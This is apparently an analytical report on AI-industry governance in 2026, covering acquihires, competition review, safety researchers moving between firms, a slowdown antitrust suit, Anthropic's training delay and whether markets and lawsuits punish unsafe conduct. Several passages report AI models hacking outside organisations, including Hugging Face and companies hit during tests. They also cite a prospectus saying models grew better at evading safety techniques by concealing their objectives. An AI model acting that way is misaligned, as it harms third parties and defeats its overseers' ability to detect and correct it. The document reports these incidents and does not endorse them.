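More is publicly known about Inflection's policies than about its conduct. In July 2023 it joined six larger companies, including Microsoft, in promising the White House that outsiders would test their models before release. Inflection's promise mattered less once it stopped trying to build the most capable models, but its researchers had moved to Microsoft, which had made the same promise. Microsoft's promise doesn't establish how thoroughly it tested what they went on to build.

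Adept lost about two-thirds of its staff, which must have made it harder to maintain and repair existing products. This is an inference from the staff numbers, since Adept had published little about its safety work before the deal. The same is true of Windsurf, a small company that built its product mainly on other developers' models. Windsurf's customers came to depend on Cognition, which had not designed the tool or hired the founders who had.

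Scale AI tested other companies' models as well as preparing training data. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, chose it as an outside evaluator. Four months later Meta bought a 49% stake in it. Summer Yue, the head of Scale's safety and evaluation laboratory, moved to Meta to lead work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Hiring her may well have made Meta more careful, but Scale lost an experienced evaluator, and other developers found it harder to trust Scale with their secrets. Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their work with Scale after the deal.

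### What competition authorities have done

In the United States, companies must tell the government about most large mergers in advance and then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. Hiring a start-up's staff doesn't trigger this requirement, and neither does a typical licence that lets the start-up license the same technology to others. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) explains that whether companies must report a deal depends on its facts, and that the authorities can challenge a deal even if the companies did not have to report it.

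In January 2026, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was beginning to examine whether companies used talent acquisition deals to avoid merger review (Reuters, *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Shortly afterwards, three Democratic senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), urged the FTC and the Justice Department to review the deals as they would ordinary mergers.

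The Justice Department has gone further in its investigation of Nvidia and Groq. It sent Nvidia a formal demand for information, and may impose a fine but probably won't undo the deal, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*. The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* gives price estimates from $17 billion to about $20 billion. The fine for failing to report a merger is a little over $50,000 a day. A year of fines would total about $19 million, roughly 0.1% of the lower estimate, so they would hardly discourage the next buyer.

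Groq is still in business. In August 2026 it announced that it was raising $350 million, and Nvidia planned to contribute. A start-up can therefore survive one of these deals, though Groq came to depend on the company that had hired away its leaders.

European authorities have had trouble applying merger rules to these deals. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring from Inflection counted as a merger, but cleared the deal because it did not expect a substantial loss of competition. The European Commission stopped pursuing the deal that month, after a court ruling limited its power to review small mergers that national governments had referred to it. WilmerHale reports that the Commission has since encouraged governments to refer licence-and-hire deals to it anyway.

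Competition authorities consider whether a deal will raise prices or weaken competition, but generally not whether the buyer will keep the safety team or continue to publish test results. A review can still help indirectly by delaying the deal, which gives staff and the public time to object. The attorneys general who supervised OpenAI's restructuring had much broader powers, and used them to obtain conditions on safety.

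### What happens when safety researchers leave

A developer that neglects safety may lose the people who care most about it, often without any deal between companies. At OpenAI, one resignation helped change a policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares. After reporters described these agreements in May, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares and released many of them from the agreements, which let them speak more freely about what they had seen.

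OpenAI set up a safety committee on its board in late May 2024, about two weeks after Sutskever and Leike left. Altman sat on it until he stepped down in September, when Kolter became chair of a more independent committee with the power to delay releases. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to criticism from its former researchers, though it may have been planning the committee before they left.

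Resignations did less to protect the safety teams. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on how to prepare for much more capable AI, left and said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. OpenAI broke up his team. In February 2026 it disbanded another team, which was responsible for explaining the company's mission and keeping its work consistent with that mission. OpenAI moved many members of these teams to other teams, so safety work may have fallen by less than the closures suggest. A change in priorities may have caused both the resignations and the closures.

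Many who left OpenAI continued the same work elsewhere. Leike built a new team at Anthropic. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, joined Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment, but left six months later for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. OpenAI has also recruited from Anthropic, hiring Dylan Scandinaro in February 2026 to lead its preparations for severe risks.

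Moving safety researchers from one developer to another can raise the overall risk even if they all continue their safety work. Suppose a developer has an 8% chance of a serious accident with 10 safety researchers, 4% with 20 and 2% with 30. If two developers have 20 each, the chance that at least one has an accident is just under 8%. If 10 researchers move, one developer's risk rises to 8% and the other's falls to 2%, so the chance of at least one accident rises to almost 10%. This happens because each additional group of 10 researchers reduces a developer's risk by less than the previous group did, so losing 10 raises one developer's risk by more than gaining them lowers the other's.

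The move could still reduce overall risk if the first developer had been ignoring its researchers, or if the second was about to build the more dangerous system. Some people come to worry about their new employer as much as their old one. According to UA.News, Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and then resigned in September 2026, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives in their rush to build self-improving AI.

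Sutskever tried to avoid this problem by founding Safe Superintelligence, a company devoted to safety, with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They said their business model would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. In 2025 Meta tried to buy the company, which investors had recently valued at $32 billion, but Sutskever refused. Meta then hired Gross, the chief executive, and Sutskever replaced him.

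A founder of Safe Superintelligence blocked its sale to Meta by refusing, but could not keep a colleague, Gross, from leaving. The company kept its stated purpose and its chief scientist, so losing Gross disrupted it less than losing most of its staff disrupted Adept. Safe Superintelligence had not released a product when Meta approached it, so there are no published tests or release decisions to compare.

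### Whether fewer developers would slow the race

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, merging teams usually makes a disaster less likely. Actual mergers have rarely worked that way. Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain to move faster. SpaceX was not building leading models of its own before it absorbed xAI, so their merger did not reduce the number of competitors. Inflection left the race, but Microsoft put its former chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, in charge of a team that later built large models of its own.

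Purchases and disagreements can also produce new developers. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, and Field reports that several people leaving xAI were starting companies. Most of these companies will never train a leading model, but as long as investors will fund experienced researchers, a merger may not reduce the number of competitors for long.

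OpenAI could also leave the race by keeping the promise in its 2018 charter to help a safety-conscious rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years, and that it would work out the details in a separate agreement with each rival.

To act on the promise, OpenAI would have to accept that the competitor was ahead, that its values were good enough, and that it was likely to succeed soon. Investors who had paid for OpenAI to win would have strong reasons to dispute all three. OpenAI would also need money to pay its computing bills after it stopped competing.

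OpenAI now gives less prominence to the promise in its 2018 charter. A statement of principles published in April 2026 does not mention stepping aside for anyone, according to Euronews (2026). In it, OpenAI says it has become a much larger force in the world and promises to be open about changes to its principles. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company had not clearly withdrawn the promise.

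Carrying out the promise could also break competition law. American law lets a company decide on its own to stop making a product, but restricts agreements between competitors to make less or to improve their products more slowly. An agreement for OpenAI to stop competing with Anthropic would be hard to defend unless it was part of a genuine joint project, and even then the authorities would examine the project's effect on competition. A full merger would face a similar difficulty. Removing a serious competitor might improve safety, but it is also the usual reason for blocking a merger.

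A lawsuit filed in California on 18 September 2026 tests whether this objection applies to a looser kind of cooperation. Four people who pay for AI services accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down, which they say would reduce the value of their subscriptions. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint focuses on 12 September, when leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on pacing. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees at several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

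The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own for safety, but they object to competitors making that decision together. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs built their case from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an exemption from competition law and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

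The companies can reply that praising a rival's essay is not the same as agreeing to follow it. If a court found an agreement, a good motive might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped American engineers from competing on price, and refused to consider their argument that cheap work would endanger the public. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

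Anthropic has since slowed down in the way the plaintiffs accept. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company would delay the main training stage of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and for longer if its safeguards were not ready. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic continued its smaller experiments during the delay, so it will recover some of the lost time. Its competitors did not commit to waiting and can use those six weeks to catch up or move further ahead.

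## Whether share prices, shareholder votes and lawsuits punish unsafe conduct

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei announced the training delay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may have been rewarding caution, but share prices move every day for many reasons. Economists therefore use event studies to estimate how much of a move came from a particular piece of news.

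### How an event study works

An event study starts with a company's daily returns, which are the percentage changes in its share price, over a period before the news. Researchers often use about a year of trading. From these returns they estimate how closely the shares normally follow the market:

*R = α + βM + ε*

Here *R* is the company's return on a given day and *M* is the market's. *β* is how much the shares usually move when the market moves 1%, *α* is the company's average return when the market doesn't move, and *ε* is the part of *R* that the other terms don't explain. For the day of the news, researchers calculate the abnormal return, *R − (α + βM)*.

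On 24 November, for example, Anthropic's shares fell 6.5% and the Nasdaq index fell 1.5%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. If *α* were zero and *β* were 1.5, the fall in the index would explain 2.25 percentage points of the drop, leaving an abnormal return of −4.25%.

Researchers then compare the abnormal return with the usual size of the share price's unexplained daily movements. If those movements have a standard deviation of 2%, an abnormal return of more than about 4% in either direction happens by chance on roughly one day in twenty. Over four days, the equivalent threshold is about 8%, so a slow reaction is harder to detect than a sudden one of the same size.

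Share prices react only to surprises, because investors have already traded on what they expected. The reaction also reflects what investors think shareholders will lose, which may be much less than the harm to everyone else.

### What accidents have cost shareholders in other industries

*How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010) examines 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. On average, the companies lost 1.3% of their market value within two days. The loss grew by about $164 million for each casualty and $1 billion if there was a toxic release.

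*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) found that shareholders lost an average of around 1% of the airline's value after a crash, far less than the crash's total cost to society. Investors seem to consider who was to blame. *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) found that share prices fell after crashes that were the airline's fault but not after other crashes.

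The largest accidents can be much more expensive. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and starting an oil spill that lasted for months. By 25 June, BP's American-listed shares had fallen from about $60 to $27, or 55%, while the S&P 500 index had fallen 11%. Assuming a *β* of 1, the abnormal return was about −44%. BP lost roughly $105 billion in market value, more than the roughly $65 billion in costs it eventually reported.

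After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, BP replaced its chief executive, set up a safety division with the power to intervene in operations, and based staff bonuses for the last quarter of that year entirely on safety. But shareholders' losses were only one reason for BP to change, because the American government had also suspended deepwater drilling and begun rewriting its rules. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, had not been enough to prompt these changes.

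Boeing's shares fell 6.6% on 29 October 2018, when a 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed and killed 189 people. News of possible American tariffs on China, an important market for Boeing, also pushed the shares down that day. By 1 March 2019 the shares had reached a record, about 23% above their price before the crash. Nine days later a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Boeing lost 11% of its market value, or about $27 billion, in two days, while the wider market rose.

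Investors bought Boeing's shares between the two 737 MAX crashes without understanding how dangerous the aircraft's flight-control software was, so the share price put little pressure on Boeing when grounding the aircraft could still have prevented the second crash. Boeing later created a board committee on safety and dismissed its chief executive. But losing tens of billions of dollars did not fix its manufacturing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, and investigators found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place.

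### The AI incidents of 2026

The two developers with the most serious incidents in the summer of 2026 had no listed shares at the time, so nobody could run an ordinary event study on either. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations, according to a chronology in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

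Private valuations are a poor substitute for share prices because they change only when a company raises money. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $500 billion in October 2025 to $1.25 trillion in November 2026. Between those dates, its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company paused some of its training and shelved a model after poor safety results. It also had to lower its fundraising target, but reports attributed this to doubts about spending on AI infrastructure.

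Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May and about $1.5 trillion at its listing price in November, counting employees' options and other shares not yet issued. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay from June, reports that the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most capable models that month, which forced the company to suspend them worldwide. The July disclosures followed. But *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed*, in The Straits Times, reports that the company's annualized revenue also rose, from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October. Investors may have lowered their estimates of the company's value because of the incidents and raised them by more because of the sales.

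Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded. KTVU reports that Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test, and that Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three. Nobody appears to have published an event study of how either disclosure affected share prices, and the effect might be too small to detect. If investors expected an incident to cost a $3 trillion company $5 billion, its shares would fall by less than 0.2%, which is well within an ordinary day's movement.

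The Google hacks happened in May, but the company disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, so shareholders had nothing to react to for four months.

Microsoft's share price is a weak, indirect measure of OpenAI's value. If an incident reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, or $125 billion, Microsoft's 27% stake would lose about $34 billion. That is roughly 1% of Microsoft's market value, assuming a market value of $3 trillion. An unrelated report about Microsoft's own sales could easily hide a fall of that size.

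Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023 after a factual error appeared in an advertisement for its Bard chatbot. Microsoft had announced a search engine that used OpenAI's technology the day before, so investors were probably worried mainly that Google was falling behind. A loss like that gives managers a reason to check their advertisements, but also to release better products quickly.

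### What the market made of Anthropic's delay

The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is the first clear case in which a listed company that mainly builds AI models slowed its own work for safety. Its shares had traded for only six days, too few to estimate how they normally move. They had also risen 12% in the two sessions before the announcement.

Other news reached investors at the same time. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them exaggerated, but investors may have taken them as a sign that its models were becoming much more capable. Also on Monday, analysts at the investment bank Baird published their first rating of the shares, which they expected to outperform, and set a target price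 of $125 (UA.News, *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*).

Nolan reports that the shares were up about 7% when the market opened and rose roughly another 8% before it closed. This timing doesn't show why they rose. Investors could have been responding to any of this news, or to other people's buying.

Even investors who disliked the delay might not have moved the price much. If it pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks, and investors valued money a year from now at about 10% less than money today, the company would lose a little over 1% of its value. That is about $15 billion at the $1.3 trillion valuation reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's shares had moved by more than that on most days since the listing. The loss would be larger if a rival took Anthropic's customers during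 the delay.

Investors had also had some warning, because on the day of the listing Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. Hindustan Times quoted him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Anyone who found this alarming could have sold then. At most, the rise on 30 November shows that a short delay need not damage a share price when other news is good. It is weak evidence of how investors would respond to a delay of a year.

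### What Anthropic told investors before it listed

Anthropic gave prospective shareholders an unusually long account of its risks. They took up 80 of the 261 pages in a draft prospectus that reporters saw in September, according to the Los Angeles Times, and 93 of the 335 pages in the version published in October. SpaceX had devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

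Some of the warnings concern whether Anthropic can tell that its models are safe. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure how well the models follow human intentions "may decline as a result". Claude also does a growing share of the company's safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment.

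The company also warned that an accident at any leading developer could hurt it by damaging the industry's reputation and provoking strict regulation. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, other American chemical companies' shares fell too, though less at companies that had already disclosed more about their environmental record (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994). Such spillovers give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety, but they also mean that a careful developer may lose money because of a rival's accident.

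Anthropic told investors that its governance might reduce their returns, but it did not promise that the public would benefit in exchange. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes the company as writing, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose."

### How the shares sold

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO* reports that investors in Anthropic's IPO placed orders worth roughly $500 billion, for nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer. A later count that included individual investors exceeded $615 billion. These orders overstate how much people wanted to invest, because investors who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more. Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Ends Lower* reports that over half of the nearly 1,200 institutions that placed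 orders received no shares.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. The same day, a group of scientists signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. The shares opened the next morning at $111.50. If the statement deterred any investors, demand from other buyers outweighed its effect.

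The price then moved sharply in both directions:

| Date | Price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83 | Anthropic sets the offer price |
| 19 November | $111.50 | First trade; the shares close 17% above the offer price |
| 24 November | $81.91 | First close below the offer price |
| 25 November | $73.85 | Lowest price of the first two weeks |
| 30 November | $106.45 | Close on the day of the training delay |
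| 3 December | $121.04 | Close after a record high of $122.18 |

The record high and the low of 25 November come from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

Investors and analysts offered many reasons for the early fall in Anthropic's share price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* describes a wider sell-off in technology shares, rising interest rates and competition from cheaper models that anyone can download. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold shares worth more than $280 million the day after the debut. An analyst quoted by Hindustan Times blamed the extra shares Anthropic had issued to meet demand. None of these explanations involved a safety failure, though traders rarely know exactly why a price has moved.

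### Why investors bought despite the warnings

Investors may have valued Anthropic's caution. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that investors reward safety when they can see it. Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's demands, which helped build customers' trust, and the company's valuation more than doubled between February and May 2026.

The same essay gives reason to doubt that investors care about less visible precautions. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 after the company replaced numerical limits in its safety policy with more general ones. It cut the score to 1.7 a year later. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Investors who cared a great deal about these changes might have demanded a lower price, but no such demand has come to light. Anthropic's valuation rose, though it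 might have risen faster with a stronger policy.

A second possibility is that investors didn't believe the warnings. Byron Deeter, whose firm, Bessemer Venture Partners, had invested in Anthropic, said of the September prospectus that "people are just reacting to a draft", according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. His firm's stake gave him a reason to reassure buyers. But others may have treated the warnings as legal protection for the company, or as a boast about how powerful its products would become.

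Investors may instead have believed the warnings but expected other people to bear most of the harm, since shareholders can lose no more than they invest. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was how "model misbehavior" affected whether AI companies could keep growing. An investor who cared about safety only as far as it affected the business would think this way.

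Share prices are an especially poor guide to the risk of human extinction. Mowshowitz compares Anthropic's shares with its bonds and observes that the two would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor who fears this can't protect herself by buying something else, so she has no financial reason to pay less for Anthropic's shares. She might refuse to invest on moral grounds, but someone else would probably invest instead.

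The risk of a survivable disaster could affect the share price, but it would be hard to tell how much. If investors thought the shares would be worth $92 if all went well and saw a 10% chance of an accident that made them worthless, they would pay about $83. They would also pay $83 if they saw no chance of an accident but were slightly less optimistic about sales. Estimates of Anthropic's value varied far more than that. Constantin reports that in October the research firm New Constructs said the company might be worth as little as $144 billion, less than a tenth of its value at the listing price.

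The listing therefore can't show which explanation is right, and different investors probably had different reasons. Rapid sales growth is enough to explain most of the demand, without assuming that buyers valued caution or dismissed the danger. The evidence from airlines and chemical plants best fits the view that investors consider accidents mainly when they expect the company to pay for them.

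### What shareholders have asked for at annual meetings

Shareholders can also put pressure on managers by voting. At large listed technology companies, they have used proposals to ask for more information about the risks of AI. These proposals are generally advisory, so managers can ignore even one that wins a majority.

The totals understate support among outside shareholders where founders hold extra votes. The last column below removes those votes, assuming that the founders voted against the proposal and that everyone else voted. If some outside shareholders didn't vote, the true figure is higher.

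| Company and meeting | Sponsor | Request | Total vote in favour | Without insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 2024 | AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions | A board committee on AI | About 10% | About 11% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Arjuna Capital, an investment firm | A report on misinformation from generative AI | About 17% | At least 42% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Arjuna Capital | A report on misinformation from generative AI | About 18% | At least 36% |
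| Alphabet, June 2024 | Trillium, an investment firm | Formal oversight of AI by the board's audit committee | About 7% | At least 15% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group | A report on how it obtains data for AI | About 36% | About 36% |

Zuckerberg could defeat the misinformation proposal at Meta by himself, even though it may have come close to winning a majority of outside shareholders' votes. The data proposal at Microsoft also failed, although no founder there could block it alone.

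None of these proposals asked a company to delay a model, test it for longer or keep it from the public, so shareholders who worry about a catastrophe have had little to vote for. The Microsoft proposal, which won the largest share of the total vote, dealt with a direct financial risk to the company, since owners of copyrighted or private data can sue. The result is weak evidence of what shareholders care about, because the proposals also differed in their wording, their sponsors and the companies they addressed.

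Institutions hold most outside votes. In the year to June 2024, the fund manager BlackRock supported 20 of the 493 environmental and social proposals it voted on. Vanguard, which manages funds of a similar size, supported none of about 400 in the United States. Both judge proposals mainly by their likely effect on the value of clients' investments, and often object that a proposal would tell managers how to run the business. Investors who own the whole market may have good reason to want more caution, but the fund managers that vote on their behalf have seldom acted on that reason.

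Some institutional investors support shareholder proposals on AI. In February 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the British manager Legal & General backed a request for Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The request won about 37% of the vote. Under its policy, Glass Lewis, which advises institutions on voting, may oppose directors if poor oversight of AI has caused shareholders material harm. Directors could therefore be punished after an accident, but only if the accident hurt the company.

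American regulators have made shareholder proposals easier to block. In February 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, gave companies more room to exclude proposals on social questions. In November 2025 the staff said they would stop reviewing most exclusions until October 2026. A company could leave a proposal off the ballot if it said it had a reasonable basis for doing so. Sponsors could still go to court, but few small shareholders can afford that.

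Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies based there require the sponsor of a shareholder proposal to own at least $1 million of their shares or 3% of the votes, and to seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Federal rules require only $25,000 of shares held for a year, or smaller amounts held for longer.

Under those federal rules, someone who bought Anthropic shares in the listing can't submit a proposal until November 2027. Even then, the founders' majority could defeat it, and a shareholder vote at Anthropic can embarrass managers but can't force them to do anything.

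### What investors must prove in court

Investors who lose money can sue a company for misleading them. Under the main American law against securities fraud, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, that they relied on it, and that they lost money because the truth came out. Before they can demand internal documents, they must already have specific facts that point strongly to dishonesty.

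Investors find it hard to sue over general safety claims because courts usually treat a statement such as "safety is our priority" as too vague to rely on. A precise promise, such as a commitment to run a particular test before every release, is easier to prove false. A listed developer therefore has a legal reason to make its public commitments less precise, which would also make them less useful to anyone trying to check its conduct.

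BP's investors had trouble linking their losses to the company's statements. They argued that they had overpaid for shares in a dangerous company because BP had exaggerated its safety improvements before the Deepwater Horizon explosion. In 2015 an appeals court refused to let people who had bought shares before the explosion sue as a group on this theory, since some of them might have bought even if they had known the true risk. The court did let investors sue as a group over BP's statements about the size of the spill, and BP settled those claims for $175 million.

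A case against Tesla came closer to AI safety. Investors accused the company and Musk of exaggerating how safe its driver-assistance software was. They pointed to several falls in the share price, including a 5.7% drop in February 2023, when Tesla recalled more than 362,000 cars because of the software. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024, ruling that the investors had not adequately shown that the statements were false or that Tesla had known they were.

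Companies are more vulnerable to investor lawsuits when they describe a problem as a possibility after it has happened. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, but did not tell the public for months. Its parent company, Alphabet, continued to refer investors to its general warnings about such problems. Investors sued, and an appeals court allowed their case to proceed in 2021. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle it.

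A developer would take a similar risk if it knew its models had broken into other companies' systems but told investors only that this might happen. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents before it listed, which makes such a claim against it harder to bring. The law here encourages disclosure, which helps outsiders judge a developer, but a company can comply by describing a danger accurately even if it does nothing to reduce it.

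Investors can sue more easily if the prospectus itself was misleading, because they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. But they can recover no more than the fall below the offer price. Someone who sold Anthropic shares at $75 could claim up to $8 a share, whether they had bought at the offer price of $83 or at $111.50. Investors who still hold their shares have nothing to claim while the price is $121.

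They must also show that their shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 in a case about the software company Slack. Anthropic let some employees sell shares from the first day of trading, so a person who bought on the stock exchange may be unable to prove that her shares came from the offering rather than from an employee. Those who bought directly from the banks don't have this problem.

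Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to supervise it. In Delaware, they must show that the directors made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for monitoring a central risk, or knowingly ignored warnings from it. In 2021, a judge allowed a suit by Boeing's shareholders to proceed, finding it plausible that the board had no real system for overseeing the safety of its aircraft. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle, less than 1% of the market value Boeing had lost in the two days after the second 737 MAX crash. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety.

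A developer can protect its directors from such a claim by making a board committee responsible for safety and sending it regular reports. Anthropic has such a committee. These steps are a useful minimum, but courts ask whether directors made an honest effort to supervise, not whether they made the right decision about a dangerous model. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets listed companies bar shareholders with less than 3% of the shares from bringing these suits. At SpaceX's listing value, a 3% stake would be worth about $53 billion.

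People who aren't shareholders may pose a greater legal threat. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, accusing them of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. The groups don't have to show that anyone lost money on shares, but they do have to persuade a court to act before any catastrophe has happened.
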